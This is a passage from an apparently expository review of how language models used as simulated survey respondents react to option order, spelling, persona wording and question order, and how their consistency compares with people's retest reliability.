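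Dividing every simulated shift by a fixed number may not correct the overreaction in a new study, because the right number could differ for another topic or another kind of message. For demographic personas, the number would be about 6.3 with Qwen and 4.4 with Gemma, but Bang and colleagues could calculate it only because people had already taken part in the same experiment.

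## How models react to option order, spelling and prompt format

The news frames in Bang and colleagues' simulations moved opinions too far, but a story about crime at least gives someone a reason to want more spent on the police. Listing "oppose" before "favour" gives no reason to change sides, so if a simulated respondent does so, the change comes from how the model produces an answer or how the researcher collects it.

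### From a letter to an opinion

Researchers often use a multiple-choice format because the answers are easy to score. The prompt contains a description of the respondent, the question, the options "A. Allow the speech" and "B. Don't allow it", and finally "Answer:". The researcher takes the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token, rescales them to sum to one, and treats the result for "A" as the probability that the respondent would allow the speech.

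The letter stands for an opinion only because the list of options in the prompt assigns it one. Its probability also depends on things unrelated to the speech, such as how often "A" follows "Answer:" in the model's training text and whether an option comes first or last. When the researcher reverses the options, A keeps its advantage but now stands for the opposite opinion.

Suppose a model's picture of the woman from the earlier sections gives odds of 3 to 2 (60%) that she would allow the speech, and that the model gives A twice the odds of B when nothing else separates them. In the simplest case, the two influences multiply. If "allow" is option A, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If "allow" is option B, they become 3 to 4, or 43%. Her more likely answer therefore depends on the order of the options, even though the model's picture of her is the same.

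| Habitual odds of A over B | "Allow" listed as A | "Allow" listed as B | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 to 1 | 75% | 43% | 59% |
| 10 to 1 | 94% | 13% | 53% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Averaging over both orders works well when the habit is weak. When it is strong, the average drifts towards 50%, because a model that nearly always answers "A" will support each opinion about half the time whatever it has learned about the woman. The averaged result then looks like a divided public. (In this simple model, a researcher who has the probabilities can recover the 60% exactly by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Someone who has only one written answer per order can't.)

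Temperature also matters. At temperature zero, a model that favors one option position 2 to 1 would always say the speech should be allowed when the options are in one order, and always say it should not when they are reversed. Repeated runs with the options in the same order would agree perfectly and so would not reveal the effect.

On questions with more than two options, averaging the answers from the original and reversed orders can also make the simulated public look more polarised than it should. For example, a model without position bias might put 10% on each of the two strong answers of a four-point scale and 40% on each of the mild ones. If being listed last quadruples an option's weight, the strong answer at the end of the list rises to 31%, and reversing the list does the same for the opposite strong answer. The average of the two orders has the right midpoint, but strong answers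 make up 38% of the total instead of 20%. To spread the bias evenly, a researcher has to put each option in each position equally often, and even then the answers drift towards an equal share for every option.

The same arithmetic suggests that option order matters little when the model strongly favors one answer. If its odds for an opinion are 99 to 1, a 2 to 1 habit only moves that opinion's probability between 98% and 99.5%. Instruction tuning often produces far more lopsided odds, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Option order may therefore have no visible effect on many questions and a large effect on the few where the model's odds are nearly even.

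### Option order in people and in models

People react to option order too. Krosnick and Alwin's respondents, who read a printed list, favoured early options, while Holbrook and colleagues found that people on the telephone tended to favour the last option they heard. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes these human effects as generally modest. A good simulation should therefore lean slightly towards early options for a printed questionnaire and towards late ones for a telephone poll. Averaging over both orders removes this human effect along with the model's own order bias, so it suits a poll that rotated its options but not one that gave everyone the same order.

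Early work on models found much larger effects. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to dozens of models. The answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When the researchers randomised the order to correct for this, the models' answers moved close to an even spread over the options, much as in the bottom rows of the table above. Evenly spread answers will most closely match those of whichever group is most evenly divided, so a model can seem to represent that group even if it has learned nothing about it.

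Those models answered without a persona prompt, and most are now old. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tried ten kinds of change, including typos, paraphrases and reversed options, on questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The models they tested tended to favour the last option. Larger models were generally more consistent, though paraphrases still affected them.

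Williams and colleagues show that reversing the answer options can shift a small model's answers considerably, even when the model is given a persona. They used Phi-3-mini, which has about 3.5 billion parameters, very few by current standards. It answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each as a member of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives, with the options reversed in half of the runs. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, after converting those from the reversed runs back to the original order. The groups' average scores were between 0.44 and 0.48 with the original order and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the reversed one.

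That is a shift of about 0.20, or 0.6 of a step on a four-point scale and nearly two steps on a scale from 1 to 10. In every group, the answers moved towards the end of the list. People who read a list tend to favour options near the start, so this shift is not an exaggerated human bias, at least for written questionnaires.

Part of the shift may come from Williams and colleagues' prompt. Its sample question listed "Agree strongly" as option 1 and strong disagreement as option 4, but its sample answer read "4: Agree strongly". A model that copied the 4 would lean towards the last option in both orders, provided the numbers stayed in place when the options moved. Williams and colleagues suspect the model's small size instead. Either way, the 0.20 figure is a poor estimate of what a large model would do with a correct example.

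Depending on the persona, 6 to 17 of the 193 questions got the same answer in every valid run, even though half of the runs had the options reversed. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a strong preference for one answer outweighs any bias toward an option's position.

Order can also distort comparisons between groups. Williams and colleagues tested OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3-mini models, each trained further on Reddit posts from forums for one group. The shift ranged from 0.13 for conservatives to 0.30 for older people. Simulated people from the Middle East averaged slightly higher than simulated Germans with the original order (0.52 to 0.50) but clearly lower with the reversed order (0.25 to 0.32). A researcher who used only one order could have reported a regional difference that came partly from the order of the options. In Stark and colleagues' experiments on people, by contrast,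 reordering the questions barely changed the ranking of countries.

### Misspellings and answer formats

A capable language model, like a human reader, can usually work out that "citziens" means "citizens", but the misspelling can still shift the probabilities of the model's answers a little. This is because a misspelled word typically breaks into different tokens than the correct one. How much the shift matters depends on how the researcher collects the answer. If the probability of "favour" drops from 51% to 49% on a question with two options, a researcher who records probabilities sees a change of two points, but one who runs the model at temperature zero sees the answer change from "favour" to "oppose".

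Counting changed answers can exaggerate a typo's effect, and a respondent close to choosing a different answer will seem sensitive to any edit. The clearest evidence that misspellings matter is Tjuatja and colleagues' test of nine models from 2023. Those models are several generations old, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were steadier, so current models may react less strongly.

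A model can also fail to give its answer in the required form. Williams and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini to copy its chosen option word for word, and discarded answers that they couldn't match to the list. With persona prompts they discarded 5% to 6% of answers, compared with a non-response rate of 0.1% to 2.8% among the real people. When the options were numbers, they discarded more than 10% for every persona. These gaps differ from people's "don't know" answers because they were most common with a particular layout, whereas people skip a question because of what it asks.

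In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that when ChatGPT simulated Americans, its average answers came close to those in the American National Election Study, a survey of voters. But minor changes in the wording of the prompt altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how current models behave. Results could still shift over time, because companies can change a model without changing its name. People surveyed again after three months might also answer differently, but some of them would actually have changed their minds.

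### Rewording the description of the person

The wording of a persona prompt has no counterpart in a human survey. The woman in the example is 45 whether a researcher writes this in a sentence or a list, and she never sees the description. If rewording it changes her simulated answers, the change comes entirely from the simulator.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tested this as part of a larger project. They rebuilt 12 published psychology experiments for simulated participants and scored each simulation on how often it supported the same conclusion as the original, such as that an effect exists and runs in a certain direction. A score of 100 means agreement on every test. A simulated faithful repeat of the human experiments, which assumed that the published results were true, scored about 85. Ten models,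 each tested with four kinds of persona prompt, scored between 36 and 59.

To test wording, Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of a prompt with the same content. One began by telling the model it was participating in the study, another asked it to imagine being a person, and the third said it had been recruited. The versions also differed in how they laid out the participant's age, gender and background, and in how they phrased the instructions. For comparison, they also varied how much the prompt said about the participant: nothing, only that it was a human participant, some demographic facts, or those facts with a life story.

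| Model | Experiment | Spread across three wordings | Spread across four amounts of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Guessing quantities after seeing an arbitrary number | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral Nemo | Students' comfort with campus drinking | 6.0 points | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Guessing quantities after seeing an arbitrary number | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Students' comfort with campus drinking | 13.3 points | 24.4 points |

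In all four cases, changing the information moved the score further than changing the wording. We'd want this from a simulator, since a life story might reasonably affect an answer but bullet points shouldn't. However, the scores from four versions will usually spread about a fifth wider than those from three, even if the versions make no difference, and the four cases come from only two models with two experiments each.

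A bigger gap is that the comparison doesn't include repeated runs of an identical prompt. Liu and colleagues do estimate the random error in each model's overall score, which implies an error of about 5 or 6 points in the score for a typical single experiment. With errors of that size, the scores from three runs of an unchanged prompt would spread over roughly 8 to 11 points. Only the 13.3 among the wording effects exceeds that range, and not by much, though some of the others could also be real because the random error may be smaller in these two experiments than in a typical one. Among the changes of information, only the 24.4 is clearly larger than random error would produce.

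The points also don't show how much the answers themselves changed. Individual tests tended to score near 0 or 100, so a small change in the answers can switch a test from "no effect" to "effect" and change the score a lot. A pollster couldn't tell from this table whether a paraphrase would change support for a policy by 2 percentage points or 10. The test included a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose results give no sign that size removes the sensitivity. Hwang and colleagues' result for paraphrases comes from small models and from reworded dilemmas, not reworded personas.

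### Changing the information or the model

More information about the participant didn't reliably make the simulations more human. Across ten models and 12 experiments, telling the model to act as a human participant lowered the average score by 1.7 points. Adding demographic facts raised it by 3.4 points, and eight of the ten models improved, but the gain varied so much between experiments that a different set could show none. Adding a life story barely changed the average, but only because gains and losses cancelled out. Agreement rose by more than 2 points for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and fell by more than 2 for 11.

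DeepSeek V3.2's score on the campus drinking experiment changed by 24.4 points depending on how much information it was given, but its overall score across the 12 experiments changed by only 2.2 points. A researcher who compared prompts by overall score would have had little reason to prefer one over another, and might then have used the chosen prompt on the kind of question where the choice mattered.

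The choice of model affected the overall score more than the kind of persona prompt did. With the same kind of prompt, the best and worst of the ten models were 12 to 20 points apart, while within a single model, the best and worst of the four kinds of prompt were 1 to 11 points apart. The typical gap between models was more than twice as wide as the typical gap between prompts. If both mattered equally, it would still tend to be about one and a half times as wide, because there were ten models and only four kinds of prompt.

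The two choices also depend on each other. Compared with no description at all, a life story helped GPT-5 Nano and gpt-oss-120B but hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Advice about how to write a persona may therefore fail as soon as somebody changes the model. (Most of the ten are small or cheaper models, so these results don't settle how the strongest models of late 2026 would compare.)

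Opinion polls show a similar spread between models. In 2025, the pollster G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a survey company, had models answer questions about Donald Trump and congressional voting as particular Americans would. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes their finding that the models missed the real percentages by between 4 and 23 points. They had compared five OpenAI models, and Verasight reports that the small GPT-4o-mini did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but this ranking does not obviously serve that interest. The ranking also shows that a newer or stronger model is not automatically a better simulator, even if it copes better with typos.

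If models err in different directions, pooling their answers should cancel some of the errors, as averaging over option orders does. Liu and colleagues tried this by drawing each simulated participant at random from one of the ten models. The mixture scored 52, and only one of the ten models scored higher on its own. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest simulation it could using digital twins, which are simulators given detailed information about a particular real person. Using newer models or combining models did not help, and some changes made the answers worse. The simulation got the overall split right on a few prominent partisan questions and failed on most others.

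Pooling can't remove an error that the models share, and some errors seem to be shared. In the 2025 comparison, the simulated share of Black respondents who disapproved of Trump was off by as much as 15 points, against an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. In a separate Pew Research Center test of digital twins a year later, Aaron Smith and colleagues found the twins especially error-prone for Black adults and for Republicans (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). The same team reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Reversing the options or rewording the persona would not obviously correct these errors, and answers that stay the same under every order, spelling and layout can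 still be inaccurate.

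## How a model's earlier answers change its later ones

A researcher who gives a language model the 1997 Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore can ask the two questions in separate conversations or in the same one. In separate conversations, the model receives only the persona prompt and one question each time, so its answer about Clinton can't influence its answer about Gore. The model therefore can't reproduce question-order effects, including those that moved people's ratings of the two men by 7 and 8 points.

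Asking the questions in separate conversations also weakens the correlation between one respondent's answers. In the poll, 22% of people answered the two questions differently. Suppose a model is told only that the respondent is an American adult, and it gets both first-place ratings right, 53% for Clinton and 76% for Gore. Its two answers are then independent, so 48% of the simulated respondents would answer the two questions differently. Stating the respondent's party in the prompt would restore part of the correlation, since Democrats were presumably more likely to trust both men.

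In a shared conversation, the model reads the earlier questions and answers before each new question. Some researchers instead send the whole questionnaire in one message, and the model writes its answers as a list. The model then reads all the questions before answering the first, as people can with a paper questionnaire but not in a telephone survey.

An earlier answer also adds to the description of the person. If a simulated woman has just called Clinton honest, her view of Gore should reflect that. Some influence from earlier answers is therefore desirable, as long as it has the right direction and size.

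### Fixing the first answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. The study used six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as whether chess is a sport or whether most lawyers are honest. Armstrong paired every two questions about the same subject in both orders, which gave 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in total. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

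Armstrong inserted "Yes" as the model's answer to the first question in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another, then asked the second question in both. The copies differ in a single token, so any difference between the second answers comes from that token.

Armstrong calls this difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose a model is asked whether chess is mainly a hobby. It gives "yes" a 40% probability if it has already said that chess is a sport, and 70% if it has said that chess is not a sport. These probabilities have log-odds of −0.405 and 0.847, so the coupling is −0.405 − 0.847, or about −1.25. It is negative because answering "yes" to the sport question makes "yes" to the hobby question less likely.

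The same coupling of −1.25 would lower a probability of 99.9% only to 99.7%, so a model can have a strong coupling without visibly changing its answers. The inserted answer changed the probability of the second answer by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models. The average was 71 points in the remaining model, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, where "yes" made another "yes" more likely for every pair of questions.

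That model behaves much like someone who repeats their first answer, which always produces a positive coupling. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, while in all three base models more than half did. Some negative couplings make sense, since a tomato that counts as a fruit is less likely to count as a vegetable. However, all the models answered the same questions, and their share of positive couplings ranged from 12% to 100%, so much of the variation must come from the models themselves.

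### One direction for yes and no

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token and updates the list at each layer. We can think of each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the point for the inserted "No" from the point for the inserted "Yes", which gives a direction in that space.

When two questions had similar directions, their coupling tended to be positive. For subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. A correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the text and in the model's state before it answered, so similar wording did not fully explain the relationship.

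The directions for different questions also shared a large part. Armstrong averaged them into one direction per model and removed it by setting every token's position along it to a constant in a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106%. This is strong evidence that the shared direction carries most of the effect.

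Removing the direction made Gemma-2-27B far worse at predicting ordinary text until Armstrong left the first token of the text untouched, since many models rely heavily on that token. With this precaution, general performance barely suffered in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B still reversed 34% and 40% of their answers to questions asked without an earlier question. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general leaning towards yes or no, so removing it to suppress order effects could also change answers that no earlier question had influenced.

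Whether a coupling was positive or negative depended mainly on the second question. Armstrong pushed the models a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards "yes", and recorded how the answer to each question changed. None of the answers moved towards "no" in the base version of Mistral-7B, but 49% did in the instruction-tuned version. The share also rose with instruction tuning in the two other pairs of models that Armstrong could compare, from 0% to 14% and from 21% to 43%.

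Changing only the system prompt reversed the typical effect in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share of pairs with a positive coupling was 12% when the prompt described an adult taking a survey and 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The shared geometry still predicted which pairs would have higher couplings, with a correlation of 0.60, so the prompt changed how the model used the earlier answer.

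Armstrong traced this to the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten heads that mattered most under the survey prompt accounted for all of the effect there, but worked against it under the assistant prompt. In the five other models Armstrong compared, the corresponding heads still produced 52% to 88% of the effect under the assistant prompt. Armstrong describes the first model's result as a reversal of the circuit. The figures are also consistent with the ten heads still pushing mostly towards "no" while other parts of the model outweighed them.

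Either way, a researcher who tests such a model for order effects while it acts as an assistant may expect the wrong direction of effect when it plays a respondent. Armstrong's survey prompt gave no age, party or other facts about the respondent, so it isn't clear how a detailed persona would change the result. The models tested are also small compared with the leading systems of late 2026, and Armstrong switched off step-by-step reasoning in the tested models that offered it.

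### What the coupling has in common with human order effects

A coupling means that answers to a later question differ according to the answer given to an earlier one, while a question-order effect is a change in the overall results when a question is moved. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question when it comes first. When it comes second, yes is the answer of 70% of those who said yes to the earlier question and 50% of those who said no to it. If the two groups are equally large, the total is still 60%, so there is a coupling but no order effect in the totals. If 70% of both groups said yes, there would be an order effect of 10 points and no coupling. The closest human results are Smith's conditional order effects, such as the marriage question that raised reported happiness mostly among the happily married.

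Pollsters can't run Armstrong's experiment on people, because they can't assign someone an opinion of Clinton. In the half of the Gallup sample asked about Clinton first, 92% of those who called him honest said the same of Gore, compared with 38% of those who didn't. On Armstrong's scale that gap is about 2.9. Much of it must come from opinions that people held before the poll, and a good simulator has to reproduce it. A simulator whose second answer didn't depend on its first would be right only if its persona prompt already contained everything that connects the two answers.

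When a model is told only to answer as a random adult, its first answer is evidence about which adult it is playing. For example, someone who says that most politicians are honest probably finds them trustworthy too. Armstrong's measure doesn't separate this reasonable inference from an unwanted bias towards "yes" or "no".

The shared direction doesn't look much like priming in people, which depends on what the earlier question was about. The models' direction is largely the same for foods, animals and politicians, which suggests a general record of having said yes. But Armstrong changed only the answer to the first question, so the experiment could not detect any effect of the question itself. Priming, subtraction or a learned norm of even-handedness could also affect these models' answers.

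### When a model is almost certain

Kang tested whether the reversing model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, satisfies the QQ equality, the rule that the share of people whose two answers differ is the same in both question orders. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from historical surveys, three were versions of those with different names, and five were new. The changed names were a check on whether the model had memorised the polls. Kang recorded the model's probabilities for the first question, inserted each possible answer in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second. Multiplying these by the probability of the inserted answer gives the probability of each pair of answers.

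For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in over half of the measurements, the threshold Kang had set beforehand for calling a pair saturated. When the prompt asked for the answers of a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, 7 of the 8 pairs that had a suitable year were saturated.

The test is uninformative when a model is saturated. If the model always says yes to both questions in either order, its two answers never differ, and the equality holds trivially. If one answer flips when the order changes, the share of differing answers jumps from 0% to 100%, and the equality fails by the largest possible margin. Neither result helps explain how the model arrived at its answers. By Kang's tolerance of 2 points, 13 pairs broke the equality and 5 satisfied it. In one of the five, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time in one order and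 never in the other, but the equality held because its two answers always matched in both orders.

The answer labels mattered too. Kang ran 13 of the pairs twice, swapping which answer was "A" and which was "B", and in four of them the swap changed whether the equality held. For one pair, the share of differing answers was 56 percentage points lower in the first order than in the second under one labelling, and 92 points higher under the other. Averages of such results are weak evidence of how the model interprets the questions.

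This was a pilot on one small, unusual model, the only one in which Armstrong found that the effect reversed with the system prompt. Near-certainty is common, though. In two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong used to evaluate the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when that question was asked alone. But many of Armstrong's questions, such as whether chess is a game, have obvious answers.

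If we read a model's token probabilities as shares of a population, a 99.9% probability of "yes" means that the simulated public is almost unanimous, which real publics seldom are on questions that pollsters ask. A probability of 50% can also mislead. It could represent a public in which half trust both Clinton and Gore and half trust neither, or one undecided respondent who could go either way on each question. Each person's two answers always match in the first case, while the respondent's two answers differ half the time in the second. Asking each question separately gives the same probabilities in both cases.

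Drawing many answers from the same prompt doesn't solve this. Kang points out that repeated draws give random variation within one simulated respondent, not differences between people. Varied personas can represent a population even if the model is certain how each one will answer, because 60 personas that always say yes and 40 that always say no give 60% yes. But all the variation must then come from the personas, so an order effect of 7 points requires a net 7 in 100 of them to switch completely from one answer to the other. Kang also warns that if some personas break the equality in one direction and others in the opposite direction, the combined answers may satisfy it by accident.

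### A housing project near or far

Order effects in a simulator can distort the comparison a survey was designed to make. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans asked about affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from their homes. Each respondent answered a block of eight questions about each distance, in random order. Each model did the same in 720 sessions, playing renters or owners with different party identities.

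On a scale from 1 to 4, people's support was 0.47 points lower for the nearby project. The drop was 0.29 points larger among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, with 0.24 points, and was the only model to meet the researchers' standard for matching people.

But Qwen's figure depended heavily on which project came first. The owner–renter contrast (negative when owners' support drops more) was about −0.06 when the nearby project came first and about −0.43 in the other order, a difference of 0.37 points. Half of the sessions used each order, so the contrast averaged −0.24, but neither order alone came close to the human −0.29. The order also shifted the contrast significantly in three other models, by 0.37 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.16 in Mistral 7B and 0.10 in Gemma 3 12B.

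Among people, the order made a difference of only 0.04 points, which was not significant. Cai and colleagues note that they did not directly compare models with people, so their results don't establish that any model was more sensitive to order. The 95% confidence interval for people is wide, from about −0.17 to 0.24, and the shifts in Mistral and Gemma fall within it. Qwen's shift falls well outside it, and a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that it really was larger than the human one.

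Order had an even larger effect on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, but averaging over the two orders hid it. On average, the model's support for the two projects differed by only 0.03 points, as if distance didn't matter. But the simulated residents preferred the nearby project by about 0.48 points in one order and the distant one by about 0.42 in the other, a shift of 0.90 points.

Other text earlier in the conversation also changed the answers. When Cai and colleagues put the original survey's ten opening questions and eight true-or-false questions about housing before the main ones, Qwen 2.5 14B's support for the nearby project rose by 0.29 points relative to its support for the distant one. The difference between owners and renters did not clearly change.

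A model's own explanations can also change its answers. Cai and colleagues had three models answer the same prompts with no explanation, with a short explanation after each choice, and with one before it. An explanation given after a choice can't influence it, so that version gives a rough baseline for how often answers change anyway. Compared with answering directly, Qwen 2.5 14B changed 4% of its choices when it explained them afterwards and 21% when it explained them first. The figures were 1% and 35% for Gemma 3, and 21% and 30% for Phi-4. Asking a simulated respondent to give reasons first may therefore change the opinions it reports.

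### A whole questionnaire in one message

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested wording and order in a simulation of the Korea Media Panel Survey, a national survey of media use. Two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean EXAONE, received a persona and all 36 questions in one message.

The wording experiment concerned short videos, which the survey calls a "short-form OTT service". In Korea, "OTT" suggests subscription streaming such as Netflix. Kim and Cho reworded the question to name YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, and left the other 35 questions unchanged. Among about 1,100 personas, reported use rose from 31.6% to 76.8% with Gemini and from 52.9% to 81.3% with EXAONE. The EXAONE result is less certain because 13% to 15% of its responses were unusable. If all of those had gone against the effect, the rise would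 have been only 11 points.

Kim and Cho had no human group for comparison, but about 62% of the people in the real survey reported watching short videos under the original wording, so that share could rise by at most 38 points. Gemini's share rose by 45 points, which suggests that it overreacted, although its personas did not have quite the same mix of ages as the population.

In the order experiment, Gemini answered the questions for the same personas three times in a fixed order, as a baseline, and once in a random order that differed for each persona.

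| Share reporting use | Real survey | Fixed order, first run | Fixed order, second run | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 69.8% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 60.1% |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9% | 40.1% | 39.0% | 49.8% |
| Generative AI | 13.8% | 41.1% | 40.5% | 46.9% |
| Social networks | 61.4% | 49.5% | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| Video streaming | 89.2% | 64.1% | 63.5% | 62.7% |

Fixed-order runs differed from each other by at most 2.8 points on each of the eight services that Kim and Cho examined. Randomizing the order changed the results in the first four rows of the table by more than that, and the result for short videos by 26.7 points. Individual answers varied more than the totals. Between two identical runs, 14% of personas changed their answer about short videos, and 32% did when the order changed.

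Random order brought the simulation closer to the survey on short videos and social networks, but moved it further from the survey on subscriptions and generative AI. Across the eight services, the average error fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points. Neither order reproduced what the real respondents heard, because their interview was much longer and placed these questions differently. It is therefore hard to say how large an order effect a faithful simulation should have shown.

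Kim and Cho don't say whether wording or order mattered more, because the two experiments counted different personas. The order experiment left out the short-video answers of personas who said they didn't use streaming, while the wording experiment included everyone. The two effects may also be connected, because the fixed order put the question about short videos right after questions about streaming and YouTube, which may have encouraged Gemini to take "OTT" literally. Clear wording removed this kind of effect for the people asked about unfamiliar issues. If Gemini resembles them, naming the apps should make the order matter less, but Kim and Cho did not test the clearer wording in a random order.

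## What repeating a survey reveals about people and their simulations

In Kim and Cho's simulation of Korean media users, 14% of the personas changed their answer about short videos between two identical runs. To judge whether that is too many, we'd need to know what share of real people change theirs when they fill in the same questionnaire twice.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed a group of people twice and also studied simulations of them. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked scripted questions about their lives, work, health, money and politics and improvised follow-ups. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for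 real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The November 2026 version of the study simulated each person with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using five kinds of persona prompt. The demographic prompt gave only age, gender, race, party and ideology. The others contained a short self-description, the person's answers to other survey questions, the interview transcript, or both the transcript and the survey answers. The researchers always withheld the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had covered almost word for word, which left 150.

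| Persona prompt | Matched the person's first answers | Matched the answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% |

People matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%, so the demographic prompt told the model almost nothing about how one person differs from another. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and the people themselves. (Three of the authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind.)

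### Simulations repeat themselves more than people do

Park and colleagues ran the interview simulation and the combined one a second time for 200 of the participants, with identical prompts and settings.

| Measure | Interview simulation, two runs | Combined simulation, two runs | The same 200 people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Personality items, same answer | 92% | 91% | 58% |
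| Economic games, same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
| Personality trait scores, correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games, correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The simulations were far more consistent than the people on every measure, but their answers often didn't match those of the people they simulated. When the interview simulation ran again, it gave the same answer to 92% of the personality items, but it matched the real person's answer on only 40%. In the economic games, its choices in the two runs had a correlation of 0.84, while their correlation with the real person's choices averaged only 0.11.

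The comparison is also a little unfair to the people. They had two weeks to forget their answers, change their minds or have a bad day, while the model received exactly the same prompt twice, with nothing in it to represent the passage of time.

People also changed some of their answers about facts. They repeated 85% of their answers on facts and behaviour, compared with 78% on political attitudes and votes. Some of the facts may have changed in two weeks, but many of these mismatches were probably slips or misreadings. A change of opinion between interviews is therefore weak evidence that the person had no opinion, because people also give inconsistent answers to factual questions.

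Not every model has high run-to-run agreement. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o simulated 100 of the participants from their interviews and repeated 79% of its answers, close to the 81% that the participants themselves repeated. GPT-4o's consistency was much closer to people's than Claude Opus 5.5's was, but its interview simulation was less accurate across the whole sample, matching 65.6% of people's answers compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o may have changed its answers on different questions from the people it was simulating. Even a simulator that changed its answers on exactly the same questions as people did would lose some accuracy by doing so.

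### A perfect copy would not get the best score

Suppose a woman answers a yes/no question by chance each time, giving her likelier answer with probability *p*. If somebody asks her twice, she gives that answer both times with probability *p*² and the other answer both times with probability (1 − *p*)². The probability that her two answers agree is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A perfect copy of a respondent, wavering exactly as she does, would match her answer as often as she repeats it herself. A predictor that always gave her more likely answer would match hers with probability *p*, the chance that she gives that answer. This predictor would match her more often than the copy whenever she leans one way without being certain.

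If a person's two independent answers to a two-option question agree 79.5% of the time, then *p*, the probability of giving their more common answer, is 0.884. A perfect copy of the person would match their answers 79.5% of the time, while a predictor that always gives the more common answer would match 88.4% of the time. Retest agreement is therefore the score of a perfect copy, and a simulation could exceed it without having any more information about the person than the copy has.

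The 88.4% figure depends on strong assumptions: every question has two options, every person is equally consistent on every question, the second answer is a fresh draw, and nobody's leaning changed between the two answers.

The assumption about equal consistency matters a lot. If people were completely certain on 59% of the questions and tossed a coin on the other 41%, their answers would again agree 79.5% of the time, because the coin tosses would match half the time. But no predictor could do better than 79.5%, since nobody can predict a coin toss. The two hypothetical publics in the discussion of Converse and Achen differ in the same way. People in both repeat their answers 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 68% in the public where most people guess and 80% in the public where everyone has an opinion and sometimes misreports it. So how well a simulator could do depends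 partly on whether people have real opinions, which is still unsettled.

Having more than two options makes little difference. If each person's two answers are independent and nobody's leaning changes, the best possible accuracy is between the retest agreement and its square root. For a retest agreement of 79.5%, that range is 79.5% to 89.2%.

Even the lower limit can fail if people remember their answers. Someone who chooses their first answer by tossing a coin and then repeats it from memory agrees with themselves perfectly, yet no predictor could have got the first answer right more than half the time. Park and colleagues found some sign of this. Their two-week correlations averaged 0.81, compared with 0.73 for earlier reliability estimates of the same questions, which used three rounds of interviews two years apart to separate random error from real change. The difference suggests that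 some people remembered their answers or that the online questionnaire produced steadier ones. Real changes of opinion would have lowered the two-week correlations.

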